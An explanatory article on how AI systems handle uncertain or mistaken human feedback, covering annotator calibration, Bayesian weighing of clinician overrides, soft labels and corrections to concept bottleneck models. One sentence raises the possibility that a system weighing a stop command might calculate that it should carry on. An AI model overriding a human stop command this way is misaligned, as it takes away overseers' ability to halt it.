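# Human error and uncertainty in feedback and interventions on AI systems

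## Human signals as evidence rather than truth

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples and judgments that people supply, and people supervise the finished systems by correcting them, overruling them and sometimes switching them off. Those people are sometimes unsure and sometimes wrong. Research on human error and uncertainty in AI studies how a system should handle such input, drawing on statistics, machine learning, robotics and psychology. Many human mistakes are harmless. *How sure is sure?*, a University of Cambridge news article about one such research project, gives the example of waving at a stranger mistaken for a friend. A clinician who wrongly overrules a diagnostic system may be making a similar mistake, with far more serious consequences.

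A *human signal* is anything a person gives a system that bears on what it should do. Someone who marks an email as spam gives a label, and someone who picks the better of two chatbot answers gives a comparison. A concept correction changes an intermediate result that the system uses to reach its answer. For example, if a bird-identification app has recorded a wing as grey, the user can change it to blue, and the app works out the species again. Grabbing the wheel from a driver-assistance system is a takeover, and pressing a button to halt a robot vacuum cleaner heading for a phone cable is a stop command. Concept corrections, takeovers and stop commands are all *interventions*, human actions that change what a system computes or does while it is running. An *override* is an intervention that replaces the system's own output or decision with the person's.

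The simplest way to handle these signals is to assume that every one is certain and correct, which is called the *oracle assumption*. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, describe it as typical of systems with a human in the loop, where the person's answer always overrides the model's. In learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn from examples, an "oracle" is an imagined source of labelled examples. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) defines a clean oracle as one whose labels the learner can always trust, and also allows for faulty oracles.

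Outside theory, people seldom state the assumption that human judgments are the truth, but it tends to show in what they leave out. Developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), the methods sections of most major RLHF papers report no statistic on how much their annotators agreed with one another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that people also treat human judgments as the truth in model evaluation and in red-teaming, where people attack a model to expose its faults.

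A person is usually in the loop because they know something the system doesn't, and if they are nearly always right, treating them as an oracle does little harm. But an expert who is certain and a tired one who is guessing can enter the same value, and a system built on the oracle assumption can't treat the two entries differently.

### Kinds of doubt and kinds of error

When a radiologist writes "possibly a lesion", a system that can store that uncertainty can use it. But if the radiologist overlooks the lesion and writes "clear", adding a confidence box to the form won't catch the error, because the radiologist would have ticked "certain". People can miss errors even in their own recorded answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that people failed to detect 91 per cent of secret swaps to preferences they had expressed. Uncertainty also doesn't imply error, since hesitant people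 are often right.

Errors also differ in whether collecting more signals reduces them. *Random error*, such as a slip of the mouse or a lapse of attention late in a shift, is unrelated to the case being judged and averages out. If each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 94 per cent. *Systematic error* recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case, and adding votes does not remove it. If annotators tend to favour answers that flatter them, the majority vote of a hundred annotators will favour flattery more consistently than one annotator does, and their agreement will look like reliability. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that RLHF rests on an often unstated assumption that human feedback behaves like independent noise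 centred on the truth, which amounts to assuming that all human error is random.

Doubt also has more than one source, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Even the best possible model of a coin toss gives only the probabilities of heads and tails. This kind of doubt, called *aleatoric*, comes from randomness, and no further information would remove it. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but can look it up. Doubt like this, from lack of knowledge, is called *epistemic*.

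Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what information is available. If a branch hides a bird's tail in a photograph, uncertainty about the tail's shape is irreducible relative to that photograph, however many people look at it. Collins and colleagues use hidden features of this kind as cases where no human can be an oracle, however expert. Yet one picture from another angle would show the tail. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes the general point that some ignorance survives any amount of further data of the same sort but disappears with a single sample from elsewhere.

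If an annotator is unsure because they don't know birds, the system should ask someone who does. If a branch is blocking the view, asking a second expert about the same picture would mostly waste their time. The system should instead collect a *soft label*, which gives probabilities over the possible answers (for example, 70 per cent pointed and 30 per cent rounded). If it demanded a single answer, the annotator would have to guess, and the system would record the guess as fact.

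Most labels are about a fact that doesn't depend on the annotator, such as whether a patient has a lesion, but there may be no fact behind a comparison. People often construct a preference on the spot, influenced by how the question is framed, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that annotators' answers often correspond to no genuine preference at all. If so, it is unclear what those answers could be wrong about.

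### The observation model

A system that treats human signals as evidence, rather than believing them outright, needs an *observation model*, which specifies the probability of each signal given the truth or given what the person wants.

For labels, the observation model can be a simple table. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) uses a confusion matrix, which lists how often a person gives each possible answer for each true answer. The oracle assumption is an extreme confusion matrix, with a probability of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every mistake. A system that treats human labels as truth implicitly uses this matrix as its observation model.

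For signals about what a person wants, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a common form. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. If *r* measures how good an option is by the person's own lights, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

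where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Say A is better than B by one unit. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, at β = 1 they pick A about 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99 per cent. As β grows without limit the oracle assumption comes back, and every choice becomes a hard constraint on what the person could want. The same form covers switching a robot off, although there the options are implicit: the person pressed the button and could have let the robot carry on.

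### Bayes' rule for a single override

Given an observation model, Bayes' rule fixes how far a signal should move a probability. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds of a lesion = old odds × P(signal | lesion) / P(signal | no lesion)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. It compares how often the person would give this signal if there were a lesion with how often they would give it if there were none.

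Suppose a diagnostic model gives a lesion a probability of 0.9, so the odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a clinician overrides it with "no lesion". Under the oracle assumption, a clinician never writes "no lesion" when there is one, so the likelihood ratio is 0 and the probability falls to 0. If the clinician is instead right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a lesion, they write "no lesion" in 20 per cent of the cases that have one and 80 per cent of the cases that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and the odds fall from 9 to 2.25. The probability is 2.25 / 3.25, or about 0.69, so the lesion is still more likely than not.

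Much depends on the accuracy figure:

| Clinician's accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Odds after override | Probability of a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.053 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 100% (oracle) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If errors are equally common in both directions, the override makes "no lesion" the more likely answer only when the clinician's accuracy exceeds the probability the model gave to a lesion, here 90 per cent. Further signals multiply the odds in the same way. If a second clinician, also right 80 per cent of the time and judging independently, writes "no lesion" too, the odds of a lesion fall to about 0.56 and the probability to 0.36.

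In the bottom row of the table, the system accepts the override as certain, so the probability falls to zero. Multiplying zero by any number still gives zero, so no later scan, biopsy or second opinion can bring the lesion back into consideration.

None of this settles who should make the decision. A hospital could accept the clinician's verdict in every case and still treat the 0.69 as a reason to order another scan. It is harder to say whether a stop command should go through such a calculation at all, because the system might calculate that it should carry on.

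### What the calculation assumes

The example takes the clinician's accuracy as known, but in practice it has to be estimated, most directly from cases where the truth came out later. The number of rates to estimate grows with the square of the number of possible answers, from four for lesion or no lesion to 256 for sixteen kinds of object. A single overall figure can mislead. A clinician who misses 35 per cent of lesions but raises a false alarm in only 5 per cent of healthy patients is also right 80 per cent of the time on an even mix of cases. Yet their "no lesion" leaves the probability of a lesion at 0.77, and their "lesion" would raise it above 0.99. Accuracy also shifts with fatigue and the difficulty of the case. Clinicians choose when to override, so their record on the cases where they step in may be better or worse than their record overall.

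The calculation also assumes that the clinician's errors are independent of the model's given the truth. Once it is known whether a patient has a lesion, the model's output should not help predict whether the clinician will judge correctly. The assumption fails if both tend to miss the same faint lesions, or if the clinician reads the model's output before giving their own judgment. Kerrigan and colleagues rely on the assumption but say it is unlikely to hold exactly.

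Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show how badly it can go wrong when the person and the model look at the same thing. Imagine that the model has already extracted everything the X-ray can reveal, and that the clinician has seen only that X-ray. The clinician's verdict then adds nothing, and the right probability after the override is still 0.9. Bayes' rule with the independence assumption gives 0.69 anyway, because it counts the same image twice. A clinician who has examined the patient is in a different position, since they may know something that isn't in the image. What an override is worth therefore depends on where the person's information came from as well as on how often they are right. (How often human and model errors coincide also matters when a system has to decide whom to ask.)

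Both failures are examples of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed observation model and how people behave. Underestimating people's reliability can do damage, as can overestimating it. If the clinician is right 99 per cent of the time and the system assumes 80, the system holds the probability at 0.69 when it should be 0.08, and largely wastes a good correction. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a misspecified model of people may end up with a worse goal than a designer could have written by hand. So replacing the oracle assumption with an observation model is an improvement only if the model is reasonably accurate.

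The model's 0.9 also needs checking. Kerrigan and colleagues note that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and they adjust the model's probabilities before combining them with a person's answer. If only 80 per cent of the cases the model scores at 0.9 have lesions, the starting odds should be 4, and an override by the clinician who is right 80 per cent of the time brings the probability to 0.5.

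*Calibration* means that stated confidence matches actual frequency, so 70 per cent of the claims made with 70 per cent confidence are true. Calibration alone does not make predictions useful. If one X-ray in ten shows a lesion, a system that outputs 10 per cent for every patient is perfectly calibrated across all patients but does not help identify which ones have lesions. Calibration also depends on the group over which it is measured. A system can be calibrated across a whole hospital while its estimates are too high for young patients and too low for old ones.

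The definition applies to people too, and a person's calibration determines how much weight their reported confidence should get. If a clinician claims to be 95 per cent sure of each verdict but is right 80 per cent of the time, a system that took the claim at face value would move the lesion's probability to 0.32, when the clinician's record supports moving it only to 0.69. Collins and colleagues found some very poorly calibrated people among mostly well-calibrated annotators, so a system that stops trusting people's answers blindly but accepts their stated confidence without checking it still relies on an oracle assumption.

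## How people report their uncertainty and how accurate the reports are

Before a system can weigh someone's doubt, the doubt has to be turned into a number, which can lose a lot of information. One example is CUB, a dataset that researchers often use to test bird-identification models. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species and had workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk describe each bird under 28 headings, such as belly colour and beak shape. For each heading, the workers also marked their certainty as "Guessing", "Probably" or "Definitely".

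A coarse scale like this requires one extra click from the annotator. In a fine-grained report, the annotator gives a probability for every option. That takes much longer, but the developer has to guess less about what the annotator meant.

### What "Probably" leaves open

A developer who wants to use an annotator's "Probably" has to choose a probability for it, because CUB doesn't record whether the annotator meant 60 per cent or 90. When Collins and colleagues tried different values, the choice sometimes greatly changed how well a model identified the birds.

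People also use the same word differently. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) therefore represents each certainty phrase as a spread of probabilities, fitted to a survey of how radiologists understand such phrases. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) ranks hedging phrases by strength and anchors the ranking with the numbers two radiologists gave for "less likely" and "most likely". Both methods capture what a phrase usually means to radiologists, which may differ from what the radiologist who wrote a given report meant.

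It is also unclear which options an annotator's doubt covers. Suppose an annotator picks "dagger" for the shape of a beak and marks "Probably". They may have ruled out a rounded beak and be hesitating only between dagger and pointed. Collins and colleagues call this *narrow* uncertainty, and an accurate record of it might be 70 per cent dagger, 30 per cent pointed and 0 per cent rounded. *Broad* uncertainty extends to every option. A developer who takes "Probably" to mean 70 per cent and assumes broad uncertainty will enter 0.7 for dagger and 0.3 for every other shape, including rounded. With ten shapes, those figures add up to 340 per cent, which is possible because the models treat each shape as a separate yes-or-no question. Collins and colleagues found that assuming broad uncertainty could make corrections much less useful, probably because it makes annotators look less sure than they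 were.

### A probability for every option

To collect fine-grained reports, Collins and colleagues built an interface called UElic. It displays a picture, a concept such as wing colour, and all the options. The annotator selects the plausible ones and drags a bar for each to show how likely it is.

CUB-S is a part of CUB relabelled using UElic. 89 people recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific each annotated all 28 concepts for two images, producing 4,984 soft labels. The selection favoured difficult images, and about half were images that two kinds of model had got wrong in all of their repeated training runs. Annotators may well have been less sure and less accurate about these images than they would be about a random sample of birds.

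To check the annotators' probabilities, Collins and colleagues compared them with the original CUB labels averaged over all birds of the same species, though they stress that these averages are not definitive. An annotator who can't see a bird's wing and honestly splits the probability between two shapes may score badly against the species average. So some of the measured error comes from detail that the reference labels lack, although manual checks also found real mistakes. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) finds that adding more examples generally doesn't remove the bias in a calibration measurement when the reference labels contain errors.

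### Measuring calibration

Collins and colleagues scored each annotator by *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency. To estimate it, one sorts the reports into bins of similar probability and computes

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |fₘ − cₘ|

where the sum runs over the bins, nₘ is the number of reports in bin m, N is the total number of reports, cₘ is the average probability stated in the bin and fₘ is the share of cases in which the feature was present. Zero is perfect. Suppose an annotator makes 100 reports:

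| Stated probability | Reports | Feature present | Actual frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 3 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.07.

If we add 900 more reports in which the annotator correctly gives zero probability to a rare colour such as purple, the ECE falls to 0.007, though the annotator is no better at judging anything difficult. Collins and colleagues note that most CUB-S annotators score well partly because they correctly report zero so often for rare concepts.

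Another problem is that the common version of ECE checks only the most likely answer, so someone who gives dagger 70 per cent and pointed 30 gets the same score as someone who gives dagger 70 and rounded 30. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) relies mainly on a measure that compares the whole distribution.

On average, the CUB-S annotators understated small probabilities and overstated large ones, like the annotator in the table. *Learning with Confidence* (2024) calls this bias overextremity. Collins and colleagues suggest that people save effort by leaving unlikely options at zero and rounding likely ones up to 100, which were the two most common values. There was another peak at 50, where the interface set the bar by default, so some of the error may come from the interface. Collins and colleagues say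 they can't tell how much.

That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern among radiologists writing ordinary reports. They compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with the reports on matching CT scans, which show more detail. Findings that radiologists called "possible" turned up more often than the word implied, and "likely" ones less often. Calibration also varied by condition and by radiologist.

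### Correcting a person's reports

Overextremity is a systematic error, so a system can partly undo it. One method is to look up what happened when the person gave a particular figure before. If their 95s have been right 80 per cent of the time, the system reads a new 95 as 80. This takes plenty of past cases at every level of confidence. Fitting a curve takes fewer, because each case informs the whole range. A common choice is a straight line in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

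log-odds(corrected) = α × log-odds(stated) + β

An α below 1 pulls extreme reports towards the middle, and β shifts every report up or down. The clinician who claims 95 per cent (odds of 19) is right 80 per cent of the time (odds of 4), so with β at 0, α is ln 4 / ln 19, or about 0.47. The system would then adjust the same clinician's 99 per cent to 90 per cent, and their 70 per cent to 60 per cent.

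The formula can't correct a report of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, because the log-odds are infinite. These were the most common answers in CUB-S, so a system would have to cap them before applying the formula, or look up how often such answers had been right.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 trials or more. With only ten, a well-calibrated person can look overconfident by chance. If the clinician is 95 per cent confident in each of ten verdicts, and the known answers show that eight were right, a perfectly calibrated person would do that badly or worse about 9 per cent of the time. In a group of 89 perfectly calibrated annotators, that would be about eight people. Collins and colleagues leave recalibration from a handful of cases to future work. A reasonable compromise is to start everyone on the group's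 average curve and adjust it for each person as their own cases come in.

Often there are no known answers to check annotators' confidence against. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) uses agreement between annotators instead. It adjusts an annotator's confidence according to how often others agreed with them when they reported that level of confidence. But if most annotators mistake birds' dagger beaks for pointed ones, this method counts their shared mistake as accuracy. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* warns that recalibrating towards agreement can worsen calibration against the truth.

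Another approach is to change what people report. Wang and colleagues' method generates substitute phrases. For example, radiologists reporting oedema (fluid in the lungs) would write "may" where they now write "present" or "likely". These substitutions would have reduced the calibration error in their data, but they didn't test whether radiologists would follow the advice.

Training people is harder. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier findings that neither telling people the right answer after each judgment nor rewarding accurate probabilities improves calibration. In its own experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. Their average α was about 0.29 at the start, so a stated 95 per cent corresponded to an actual probability of roughly 70 per cent. They then practised with an AI that was right 94 per cent of the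 time. Each novice saw its judgments in one of three forms: cautious probabilities that understated its accuracy, well-calibrated and therefore more extreme probabilities, or answers without probabilities.

When the novices later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious version were better calibrated. Their α had risen to about 0.55, at which a stated 95% corresponds to a probability of about 83%. They showed little sign of having become better than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones, so a general shift towards caution probably explains much of the gain. A recalibration curve fitted to enough cases with known answers can make that kind of shift afterwards, without any training.

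### Cheaper ways to record doubt

Fine-grained reports are slow to collect. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people to label small, blurry photographs with the most likely category and its probability, optionally a second category and its probability, and any categories they could rule out. The median time was 32 seconds per image, against 1.8 seconds for a single answer. With six people per image, these labels trained models about as well as an earlier set with about 51 people per image, but they took more total time, 192 seconds per image against 92. Needing only six people may still be worth the extra time if the annotators are radiologists. Asking six people for only the top category and its probability would take an estimated 77 seconds per image, and models trained on those labels did only slightly worse on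 most measures.

The earlier set used *pooled* labels, in which many people each give one answer and the share who choose an answer becomes its probability. Annotators don't have to estimate probabilities, but pooling measures disagreement between people rather than each person's doubt. If every annotator is 51 per cent sure of one category and 49 per cent sure of another, they all give the same answer, and the pooled label gives that category a probability of 100 per cent. If half the annotators are certain of a dagger beak and half are certain of a pointed one, the label is split 50–50, just as it would be if they had all been unsure between the two. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) therefore separates how confident each annotator is, how reliable they are, and how much they disagree.

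Because people are poor at putting numbers on their doubt, Pavlovic and colleagues asked 480 annotators to answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each of the ten digits that a handwritten figure might be. In one version of their scoring, "Unsure" counts half as much as "Yes", so "Yes" to 4 and "Unsure" to 9 becomes 67 per cent for 4 and 33 per cent for 9. The answers show which digits an annotator considers possible, but the weight of one half is still the researchers' choice, just as the value of "Probably" was.

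Recording response time requires no extra work from the annotator. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds on a psychological model in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. The further apart two options are in value, the faster the evidence builds up, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites experiments in which people correctly inferred the strength of others' preferences from their response times. But people are also slow when they are distracted or the text is long. *Are you sure?* (2024) compared drivers' response times with their stated confidence in deciding whether to turn left across traffic. The correlation was −0.27, so one accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. This suggests that response time is a weak substitute for asking people how confident they are.

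### Whether bad reports are worse than none

If people misjudge their own confidence, a system might do better to ignore the confidence they report. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) notes that the least skilled annotators tend to overrate themselves, so the worry is greatest for them. Collins and colleagues reply that forcing people to express certainty they don't have may be worse, especially when nobody could be certain, such as when a tail is hidden from view, but they don't test this directly.

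Who is right depends on what the system would do without the reports. For example, an annotator might be right on 90 per cent of the easy half of the cases and 60 per cent of the hard half. They would claim 95 and 70 per cent if mildly overconfident, and 99 and 90 per cent if heavily overconfident. The table shows the average squared difference between the probability the system assigns to the annotator's answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

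| What the system uses | Mildly overconfident | Heavily overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, taken as certain | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| The answer and the annotator's overall accuracy (75%) | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Stated confidence at face value | 0.171 | 0.214 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.165 | 0.165 |

Overconfident reports beat the oracle assumption in both columns. The objection has merit for the heavily overconfident annotator, whose reports do more harm than good if the system already has the annotator's overall accuracy. But those reports still separate easy cases from hard ones, and recalibration fully recovers that information. Underconfidence can be worse than forced certainty. Someone who is right 95 per cent of the time but always claims 60 per cent confidence scores 0.17 if the system takes that figure at face value, and a better 0.05 if it treats their answers as certain.

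*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found something similar in experiments where agents, not specifically people, exchanged probabilities over several rounds. Joint performance fell from round to round because the agents' reports were miscalibrated and the agents tended to drift towards the previous speaker's view. Recalibrating each agent's reports recovered part of the loss, and a correction that also used the previous message recovered nearly all of it.

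All this favours collecting people's confidence and correcting it before use. A system can recalibrate an exaggerated 99 per cent months later, when the true answers are known, but if the form recorded only the label "dagger", someone would have to go back and ask how confident the person was. The objection to using reported confidence is strongest where the true answers are never known, because the system then cannot reliably tell how often a particular person is right when they report 99 per cent.

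## Correcting a model's intermediate concepts

Recalibrating a person's stated confidence, such as "70 per cent", is only worthwhile if the system can accept it as input. An ordinary neural network identifies a bird in a photograph through a long series of numbers that a birdwatcher can't interpret, so a birdwatcher who disagrees can only replace the final answer. A *concept bottleneck model*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts features that people have names for, such as wing colour, and then predicts the species from those features. The user can check each feature and change any that look wrong.

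Correcting a model's concepts is attractive in medicine. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters* that clinicians hesitate to use accurate melanoma detectors whose workings they can't check. With a concept bottleneck model, a dermatologist could check whether a mole has the streaks the model recorded. But if the dermatologist is unsure or wrong about the streaks, that uncertainty or error passes into the diagnosis.

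### From picture to concepts to label

The model has two parts. A concept predictor, g, takes an input x, such as a photograph, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, which we can read as the probability that the concept is present. A label predictor, f, takes those numbers and outputs the label y:

y = f(g(x))

In an intervention, a person overwrites the value of one concept, and the system runs f again with the new value, without changing g or f themselves.

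Suppose a model tells Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by two concepts, a striped chest (c₁) and a warm-coloured eyebrow (c₂), and f computes

log-odds(Savannah) = 6·c₁ − 3·c₂ − 2

In one photograph the eyebrow is clearly not warm-coloured, so c₂ is 0. The chest has faint stripes, but g gives them a probability of only 0.1. The log-odds of a Savannah sparrow are then −1.4, a probability of 0.20, so the model predicts "Le Conte's". A user who notices the stripes can change c₁ to 1 without knowing either species. This raises the log-odds to 4 and the probability to 0.98, so the prediction changes to "Savannah".

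A user who is only 70 per cent sure that the chest is striped can enter 0.7, because f accepts any number between 0 and 1. With that input, f gives a probability of 0.90, which is too high. If the user is well calibrated, the chest is striped in 70 per cent of such cases, for which f gives 0.98, and plain in the other 30 per cent, for which it gives 0.12. The probability should therefore be the weighted average of the two, 0.72.

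| Value entered for "striped chest" | Probability of Savannah, value fed straight into f | Probability of Savannah, averaged over both possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When the person gives a probability of 0.4, the two methods favour different species. They agree at 0 and 1, so a developer who tests the model only with certain corrections won't notice the difference. Averaging takes a lot of computation when many concepts are in doubt, since 20 uncertain concepts have over a million combinations, though a developer could sample some of them. Collins and colleagues instead replace the model's value with the person's probability.

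### When the person is unsure

Collins and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to directly study uncertain users of concept-based models. They started with artificial uncertainty, which they could control exactly. Most of their results are for *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number and so can keep information that the named concepts leave out.

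For their most controlled test, the researchers built a dataset called UMNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each example has ten images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The concepts record which images show a 1, and the label is the number of 1s. A setting called δ controls the uncertainty. An image of a 0 gets a random concept value between 0 and δ, and an image of a 1 gets one between 1 − δ and 1. They also blended each image with one of the opposite digit in the same proportion, so that the image was as ambiguous as its concept value.

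For models trained on labels with no uncertainty, even a little uncertainty made interventions significantly less useful, and by δ = 0.6 the drop was steep. Yet up to δ = 0.5, every concept value is still on the correct side of one half, so rounding it to 0 or 1 would recover the truth. Without rounding, a label predictor that simply added up the values at δ = 0.4 would count two 1s in a row of ten 0s, because the values for images of 0 average 0.2. The actual label predictor was a small neural network, but one trained only on 0s and 1s has had no chance to learn that 0.3 means 0. The blending also makes the uncorrected concepts harder to predict, so soft corrections may not account for the whole drop. Above δ = 0.5, some information is lost, and at δ = 0.6, one in six images of a 0 gets a value above one half.

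The obvious remedy is to train on uncertain concept labels while keeping the final label certain. This worked fairly well in UMNIST. After corrections to half the concepts, models trained at a δ of 0.2 or 0.4 did better on test data with a δ of 0.4 or 0.6 than a model trained on certain labels, so the uncertainty in training didn't have to match the user's exactly. But Collins and colleagues found that too much uncertainty in training did harm. That makes sense, because as δ approaches 1, the values for 0s and 1s come from the same range and the label predictor can learn nothing from them.

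At moderate levels of δ, UMNIST's simulated annotators are severely underconfident, because a digit they call 30 per cent likely to be a 1 is always a 0. The real annotators of CUB-S tended to be overconfident. UMNIST is good evidence that models trained on labels that express no uncertainty mishandle soft values, but weaker evidence about how much training on soft values would help with real people.

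The researchers found a similar pattern when they added artificial doubt to CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays labelled with 14 findings. The model's task was to predict the label "No Finding" from the other 13. The results were different for CheXpert's real "uncertain" marks, which appear on about 5 per cent of its annotations. Interventions worked better when the researchers entered these marks at test time as a value above 0 instead of as 0, apparently because the model could then distinguish "uncertain" from "absent". Training on the marks made little difference, partly because they are rare. Some of the marks may also come from the process that extracted the labels and not from a radiologist's doubt.

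### Real doubt about birds

A developer using CUB has to decide what number "Probably" stands for and whose uncertainty to use. Collins and colleagues got much better results when they entered the average of all annotators' labels for a species than when they entered one person's answers about one picture. Models trained on these averages also performed better when given individual answers. Training on the averages is therefore promising, but the result from entering them at test time overstates the benefit, because someone who could look up the average for the right species would already know the species.

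CUB-S, with its detailed probabilities from 89 people, was harder still. Models trained on the coarser uncertainty in CUB recovered only some of the lost performance. Another test used an idealised strategy called Skyline, which is given the true species and every answer the person would enter. At each step it picks the correction that most raises the probability of the true species. Accuracy rose quickly at first and then fell, because by the end only harmful answers were left to enter. Corrections to the colour of the upperparts tended to be among the last. Some human answers turned a wrong classification into a right one, and others made a right classification wrong.

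Part of the loss happens before anyone makes a correction. Researchers who use CUB usually cut its 311 yes-or-no concepts to 112 to avoid features with too few labels. The CUB-S annotators put much of their probability on options that this filter removes, so the models could not use that probability.

Plain concept bottleneck models did worse than concept embedding models on these tests. When only half the concepts in UMNIST were labelled in training, corrections lowered the plain models' accuracy, and uncertainty in the corrections lowered it further. Real datasets rarely label every relevant concept, so Collins and colleagues consider the embedding models safer.

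### Errors in the labels the model learned from

People also make mistakes when they label the training data. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, simulated such mistakes by flipping each concept label in CUB with a fixed probability. They corrupted the species labels too, but found that concept errors alone did almost as much damage. They measured how accurately the model identified species without help and after someone had corrected every concept perfectly.

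| Concept labels flipped in training | Accuracy with no corrections | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | about 58% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 30% | about 23% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With up to 30 per cent noise in the training labels, perfect corrections raise the model's accuracy above the 74.3 per cent that a model trained on clean labels reaches without corrections. At 40 per cent noise, accuracy stays below that level even with perfect corrections. An intervention corrects the values that go into f, but f was itself trained on the faulty labels. For Le Conte's sparrow, at 40 per cent noise, informative concepts such as a grey back had lost most of their weight in f and irrelevant ones had gained some, so a user who correctly enters "grey back" barely affects the answer.

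These flips are random errors, which should average out over enough examples, but that can take a lot of examples. At 40 per cent noise, annotators would record a feature for 60 per cent of the birds that have it and 40 per cent of those that don't, so a label is weak evidence about any one bird. The problem is worst for rare features. If 5 per cent of birds have a crest, annotators would record one on 41 per cent of birds, and only 7 per cent of those birds would really have it. CUB has fewer than 60 photographs per species. On AwA2, a set of 37,322 animal photographs, the model lost only 9.4 percentage points at 30 per cent noise, against about 51 on CUB, and the larger number of photographs may be one reason.

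Park and colleagues found that most of the harm was concentrated in about 23 per cent of the concepts. At 40 per cent noise, the model predicted these correctly only 40 per cent of the time, worse than a coin toss, and the others almost 99 per cent of the time. Its overall concept accuracy of 85 per cent obscures this gap because it averages the two groups. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts in the clean model were all among the harmed 23 per cent.

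Users' mistakes also do more harm to models trained on noisy labels. When the researchers deliberately entered wrong corrections, the first few reduced these models' accuracy much more than that of models trained on clean labels, which lost little.

The researchers' remedies help a little. They trained models with *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which looks for network settings that still work well after small changes. On CUB this raised accuracy from 50.4 to 54.2 per cent at 20 per cent noise, but only from 4.0 to 5.0 per cent at 40 per cent noise. When they simulated corrections, they also started with the concepts the model was least sure about, because those were often the vulnerable ones.

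### How many concepts to correct

Skirzyński and colleagues studied what happens when the expert making corrections is good but fallible, which tests with perfect corrections can't show. They used pictures of two types of fictional robots, Glorps and Drents. They wrote the rule that decides a robot's type themselves, so they knew exactly which body parts mattered. Their system picked the robots for which a correction was most likely to change the answer and started with the most influential concepts. The table gives the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model with all seven relevant concepts. One of the correctors is a large language model (LLM) that answered questions about each picture.

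| Source of corrections | None | Up to one concept | Up to three | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| LLM, right about 80% of the time | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

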